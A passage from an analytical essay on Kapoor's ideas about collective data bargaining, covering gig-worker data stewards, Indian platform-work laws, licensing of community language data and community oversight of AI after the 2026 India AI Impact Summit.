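Another difficulty with the ownership argument is that customers and restaurants also help produce the record of a delivery, so it is hard to say what share belongs to the rider. But Kapoor's case for bargaining does not depend on ownership. Unions asked to see a company's accounts because they needed the information, without claiming to own the accounts.

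### What a steward could do for drivers

Under Kapoor's proposal, drivers would pay a fee to a community data steward, share their data with it and authorise it to negotiate for them. The steward would collect their concerns and take specific demands to the platform. It might ask how the platform calculates pay and assigns jobs, or ask it to stop collecting data from drivers' phones during their breaks. It could also advise drivers on what to share and audit companies that use their data.

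The weakness is that Kapoor expects the demands to emerge from discussions with the platform but describes no penalty for a platform that refuses to take part. If Swiggy could suspend workers who went on strike, another platform could suspend those who joined a steward. The pooled data might help them prove this had happened, but they would still need a court, a regulator or a strong union to get their accounts back.

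ORF suggests that the government could require data cooperatives in establishments with more than 20 employees. Workers would then not need their employer's goodwill to set one up. Platforms usually treat their workers as contractors, though, so the rule would have to cover contractors too.

Driver's Seat, the American drivers' cooperative, avoided this problem by earning money for drivers without having to win a negotiation with Uber. As Kapoor described it in 2021, the cooperative sold data on drivers' journeys to city agencies for planning and shared the proceeds with its members as dividends. But a city that buys traffic data has no say over how Uber sets fares or ratings, so drivers earned extra income without gaining more control over their work.

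Driver's Seat is therefore better evidence for pooling data than for bargaining with it. Kapoor is also uneasy about this kind of business, and calls the commodification of community data "not ideal" when discussing Streamr, which helps people sell their data together. A case in the Netherlands is closer to what she wants. Ola drivers asked the Indian ride-hailing company to send their data to their union's data trust, so that the union could use it in collective bargaining.

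Indian states have since begun to regulate platform work. In 2023 Rajasthan passed the country's first law for platform workers, which set up a welfare board and a transaction fee to fund social security. Karnataka's Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act of 2025 comes closer to Kapoor's demands. It lets workers seek information about the automated systems that affect their working conditions, including their earnings, and generally requires platforms to give 14 days' notice and written reasons before dismissing them.

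Those rules address two of the Swiggy strikers' problems: unexplained ratings and the sudden loss of an account. They do not create a steward to negotiate over what data the platform collects or how its software uses that data. A rider in Bengaluru can ask how the system works, but would still need a union or another organisation to get it changed.

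## What does she want from AI governance?

Kapoor wants communities to be able to negotiate over the data that goes into AI systems, as she wanted platform workers to negotiate with Swiggy or Uber. Her main statement on this is an article she wrote for the Indian news site The Wire the week after the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. More than 100 countries took part in the summit, which produced a multilateral declaration, as Nadkarni reports in *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

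### A slogan about rights

On the opening day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented an AI framework called MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". The N stands for national sovereignty, which he explained with the slogan "Jiska data, uska adhikar". Kapoor translates this as "Your data, your right".

Kapoor welcomed the slogan because it ties sovereignty to people's rights, while companies sell sovereignty as a service and governments use it as a weapon. She concedes that Modi may only have wanted a catchy phrase, but she treats it as a promise and asks how it could be kept.

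Kapoor says most of the summit was about access. Speakers used "democratising AI" to mean who could use the models, in which languages and how widely. Developers are building datasets in more Indian languages, but largely to make their models perform better. "Inclusion", which once meant access to social protection, had come to mean getting people onto platforms. A woman who can now talk to a chatbot in her own language has gained something, but she has no more say than before over where its training data comes from or who profits from it.

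Kapoor thinks the Indian state has a similar problem. At the summit it signed agreements on data centres, data sharing and compute (the processing power AI needs). She argues that these agreements deepened India's dependence on American technology companies with close ties to US industrial policy, and so weakened its position in later negotiations. She also criticises Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, for dividing countries in the Global South that might have bargained together. She thinks the value in AI goes to the owners of infrastructure rather than to the workers who label the data.

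In her article, Kapoor gives no figures for these agreements and does not consider what India could have built without them. Foreign data centres might make India both more dependent and more capable. In *Inclusive Digital Public Infrastructure Expands Public Power and Value*, Schoemaker and De Souza (2025) call complete digital sovereignty a chimera and point out that even Russia still relies heavily on foreign components. The terms of India's agreements, such as whether it can change suppliers later, therefore matter more than the fact that it signed them, but Kapoor does not discuss those terms.

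### The case for access first

The Indian government has reasons to put access first. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from MP-IDSA, a think tank that the defence ministry funds, praised the summit's focus on inclusion. It favoured voluntary mechanisms with some accountability, and outcomes that were workable in India and served its strategic interests. A senior civil servant, Saurabh Garg, chaired the summit's working group on democratising AI resources, according to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026). Inclusion remained a theme in May, when the IT ministry's most senior official gave the opening speech at a conference on "inclusive AI" that the Indian School of Business organised with the ministry (ISB, 2026).

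One argument for moving quickly is that a farmer who cannot read could use a voice assistant this season to find out what is killing her crop. She might wait years if developers first had to reach an agreement with every language community. Licence fees and legal work would also be a bigger burden for a small Indian company than for an American one with a large legal department, so rules meant to limit Big Tech could end up protecting it.

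Kapoor does not oppose access, but she says it falls short of what the slogan promised. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rights can come later. The best reason for settling rights early is that a community has more to bargain with before a developer trains on its data than afterwards.

### From users to rights holders

Kapoor wants policymakers to talk about citizens or *rights holders* instead of "users". A rights holder has entitlements and the standing to negotiate terms of service that a user can only accept. The change would also give more weight to data cooperatives, since their members want to bargain as well as get a slightly better service.

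She applies this to language datasets, which she regards as stores of community knowledge. If a company builds a profitable product from one, the speakers have helped create its value and should not be treated merely as beneficiaries. She mentions two efforts to act on this idea. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has been considering licences, and Mozilla's data collective lets people declare terms for the use of data they share. Kapoor calls such "frictions" necessary to slow the mass collection of data. She does not say whether they have led any developer to pay more or change a product.

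The Hindi slogan literally means that the right belongs to whoever the data belongs to. This is easy to apply to a bank statement but harder to apply to a language, because a language belongs to everyone who speaks it.

### Licensing a language

Suppose that a cooperative of people who speak Tulu, a language of coastal Karnataka, has recorded and transcribed 500 hours of conversation. An AI developer wants the recordings for a voice assistant. The cooperative could ask for:

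- a fee, and a share of the assistant's revenue;
- a ban on using the recordings to clone speakers' voices or identify callers;
- the right to test the assistant on different dialects, and a deadline for fixing serious errors;
- free use of the assistant in local schools and clinics;
- a new agreement before the developer uses the recordings in another model.

The contract would also have to specify what happens if the developer breaks these terms. Deleting the recordings would not remove what a model had already learned from them, so the cooperative might ask the developer to pay compensation or withdraw the model.

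How much of this the cooperative could get depends on what the developer would do without its recordings. Suppose the assistant would be worth 10 million rupees to the developer with the recordings, and 6 million with speech scraped from online videos. The developer would then pay at most 4 million rupees for the recordings. If it could raise the value of the scraped version to 9 million by adding computer-generated speech, it would pay at most 1 million. Every other demand that costs the developer money, such as testing or free use in schools, has to come out of the same amount.

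The law could strengthen the cooperative's position. If scraping without permission exposed the developer to an expected 2 million rupees in legal costs, the scraped version would be worth 7 million and the cooperative could ask for up to 3 million. A licence alone cannot do this, because it binds only the company that signs it and a competitor could still scrape the videos.

The developer still needs some real Tulu speech to produce synthetic speech, and more to check that it sounds right. The cooperative could therefore keep some recordings private and charge developers to test their models on them. This would also address Kapoor's complaint that people who evaluate models receive little of the value they add.

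For a small language like Tulu, there may be little material online to scrape, which makes the recordings harder to replace, but the market for an assistant is also small. Hindi has a much larger market and far more material for developers to take without asking. If the state government wanted a Tulu health helpline, it could help the speakers by requiring its contractor to license the speech data from them. The government would still have to decide, as in Whitefield, whether the cooperative could speak for people who had never joined.

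### Open systems and micro-sovereignty

India already has large digital systems of its own, including Aadhaar, which the state runs, and the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between bank accounts and is run by a non-profit company owned by banks. According to Data2X, Kapoor argues that openness does not guarantee fairness in such digital public infrastructure, which supporters often present as an open and neutral public good. An open system may depend on closed ones, powerful organisations may capture it, or its rules may leave the public with little influence.

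Companies can capture a system even if it stays open. A payment network could publish its standards and let any company build an app for it, yet most people might still use the two apps with the largest marketing budgets. The owners of those apps would then have a lot of influence over changes to the network. A neighbourhood association would also be free to build an app, but that freedom would be of little use to it.

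Schoemaker argues that digital public infrastructure gives sovereignty to national governments rather than communities, and that other organisations often control its core technology, so the state may not be fully in charge either.

In response, Kapoor proposes a "big public" that would bargain with platforms and institutions and devise its own ways of holding them to account. She also proposes *micro-sovereignty*, which is a community's own control over digital infrastructure. Uber drivers who negotiated over their data would be part of the big public, even though Uber still owned the app. If they built and ran their own app, they would have a degree of micro-sovereignty.

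Her examples of micro-sovereignty are community broadband networks in Brazil and the social network Mastodon. In a community network, residents help set up and run the local connection, so they can decide where it goes and what it costs. Mastodon consists of many separate servers that can exchange messages. Each server has its own rules, and users who dislike them can move to another server and keep their followers.

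Neither example gives a community complete control. A local network usually has to buy its link to the wider internet from a larger provider. On Mastodon, the person who runs a server can make all the decisions unless its members have agreed otherwise, so members may be able to leave easily but have no vote. Running either also costs much less than training an advanced AI model. A language community could reasonably hope to control its recordings, tests and perhaps a small speech model, but it would probably still depend on someone else's chips.

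India also has community networks. Srivastava argues in *Community Networks* that they can work in remote areas where centralised government and company schemes often fail, because the networks take account of local geography and needs. This practical argument for micro-sovereignty does not depend on a theory of rights.

In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Rafael Grohmann, who studies digital labour, describes an idea similar to Kapoor's, which he calls "popular digital sovereignty". He developed it from research with social movements and cooperatives in Latin America. He complains that the current debate treats sovereignty as a contest between states and Big Tech and avoids the question of who benefits. One housing movement he discusses came to see community-owned technology as part of its struggle. He says such communities sometimes work with the state and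 sometimes outside it. Kapoor also leaves room for both, since she thinks communities may have to define sovereignty in opposition to the state.

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, gives people influence in a more modest way. Banks, payment companies and consumer groups meet every quarter to give feedback to the central bank, which owns Pix. Schoemaker and De Souza present this as a working example of broader participation. On Kapoor's ladder it would count as consulting, because the central bank still makes the decisions, but it reaches everyone who uses a national system without their having to build another.

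### What makes women trust a digital service?

People are unlikely to take part in running a digital system they are afraid to use. In 2023, Kapoor and two Aapti colleagues, Suha Maqsood Mohamed and Ava Haidar, organised a session on this problem at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference on internet policy. The forum's *Unbundling Trust to Accelerate Women’s Digital Inclusion* (2023) says few Indian women had taken up digital public infrastructure. They were less likely to own a device or be able to travel, and they might trust the systems less.

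Kapoor led a two-year study of women's digital trust, according to her Asian Development Bank speaker biography. The study's main finding, according to Data2X, is that women gain confidence when they learn together and can experiment without shame or fear. Self-help groups, cooperatives and offline support help them avoid fraud and try new technology, including AI, on their own terms.

It is hard to judge how widely this applies. The Internet Governance Forum's *Testing for User Trust in Digital Platforms* (2025) says only that the evidence comes from two years of research on women's digital experiences in India, and neither it nor Data2X gives a sample size or explains how Aapti chose the women. *Centering Trust in Product Design* (2024), a separate brief from the Indian Institute for Human Settlements, blames distrust on apps that are hard to use, especially for low-income people with little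 digital experience. That may also explain some of the distrust here.

Haidar's *Trustworthy Women* describes the women whom others in rural India turn to for help: community health workers, nutrition workers and local bank agents. A health worker usually comes from the village or has married into it, and people see her as educated and good with technology. Some women ask her to send money to relatives from her own payment account, or to show them how to use a phone.

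Haidar calls these intermediaries "trustees", and people already know them, as they would not know a newly created data steward. But they also collect large amounts of data about the same women for the government. A health worker who records a pregnancy on a state portal has no clear duty to refuse if an official later wants to use that record for something else. Some nutrition workers already spend more than nine hours a day on a job that is officially five, and enter data on their phones until midnight. Giving them a steward's duties as well would be unreasonable without better pay and fewer forms.

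Aapti turned its research into the Trust-o-Meter, a questionnaire that companies can use to check how well their platforms earn women's trust. *Trust-o-Meter for Payments* starts with ten questions about new users, including whether the app works on a poor connection, lets people practise before sending real money, lets them cancel a payment and offers help from a person. These features are sensible, and a woman who has lost money by tapping the wrong button would probably value them more than a seat on a committee.

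None of the ten questions is about whether women have a say in how the platform uses their data, and the stated purpose of this part is to increase adoption. That is close to the kind of inclusion Kapoor criticised at the summit. Increasing adoption can be consistent with her criticism if confidence leads women to make demands of a platform, but Aapti's published findings cover women's confidence, not whether they go on to make those demands.

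### Audits, refusal and AI safety

Kapoor argues that people define AI safety too narrowly. She writes in The Wire article that participants at the summit largely discussed platform safety as a matter of AI governance, and then reduced governance to technical risk and compliance. This left out who owns the infrastructure and compute, who controls the data, how concentrated the market is and how companies compete for talent.

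The Tulu assistant shows why she connects these subjects. Its developer could use the recordings to clone people's voices even if the assistant passed every accuracy test. If no other company offered a Tulu assistant, speakers who objected would have to accept this or go without one, and a better accuracy test would not help them.

She still wants testing, and her remedies include independent evaluations, audits in the public interest, collective scrutiny and organised resistance to harmful or exploitative models. These would add to what governments and companies do, and she thinks they matter most where a government can't or won't regulate. She says research supports this last point but does not cite any. Neither The Wire article nor Data2X's account of her interview mentions catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI.

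India's arrangements lend some support to her view that governance leaves communities out. The IT ministry has set up an expert committee, chaired by the ministry's secretary, to advise on AI policy. The members listed in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* come from three industry bodies and two institutes of technology.

*AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) describes one effort to broaden participation around the summit, a project called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI), which held its own events alongside it. Kapoor was one of the project's advisers (Global Network Initiative, *Our Advisors for MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*), as was Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who also sits on the ministry's committee. Advising the project doesn't come with a vote on policy, but it does give critics such as Kapoor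 a route to people who advise the government.

It is much more doubtful that community bodies could restrain frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. An outside auditor can question a public chatbot but needs the company's permission to inspect its training data or unreleased models. Organised refusal is also weak, because a company that trains on text from across the internet would hardly notice if one language community withdrew its recordings.

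Refusal works better when the company needs something it cannot easily get elsewhere. Data labellers with specialist knowledge could stop work, or a state health department could decline to buy the Tulu assistant after an audit found that it often misheard the names of medicines. The health department's refusal would depend on officials who read the audit and are willing to act on it, so community oversight would still need help from the state whose failings it is supposed to make up for. That refusal would also affect only the model's use in Karnataka, and the company could go on developing its next one.
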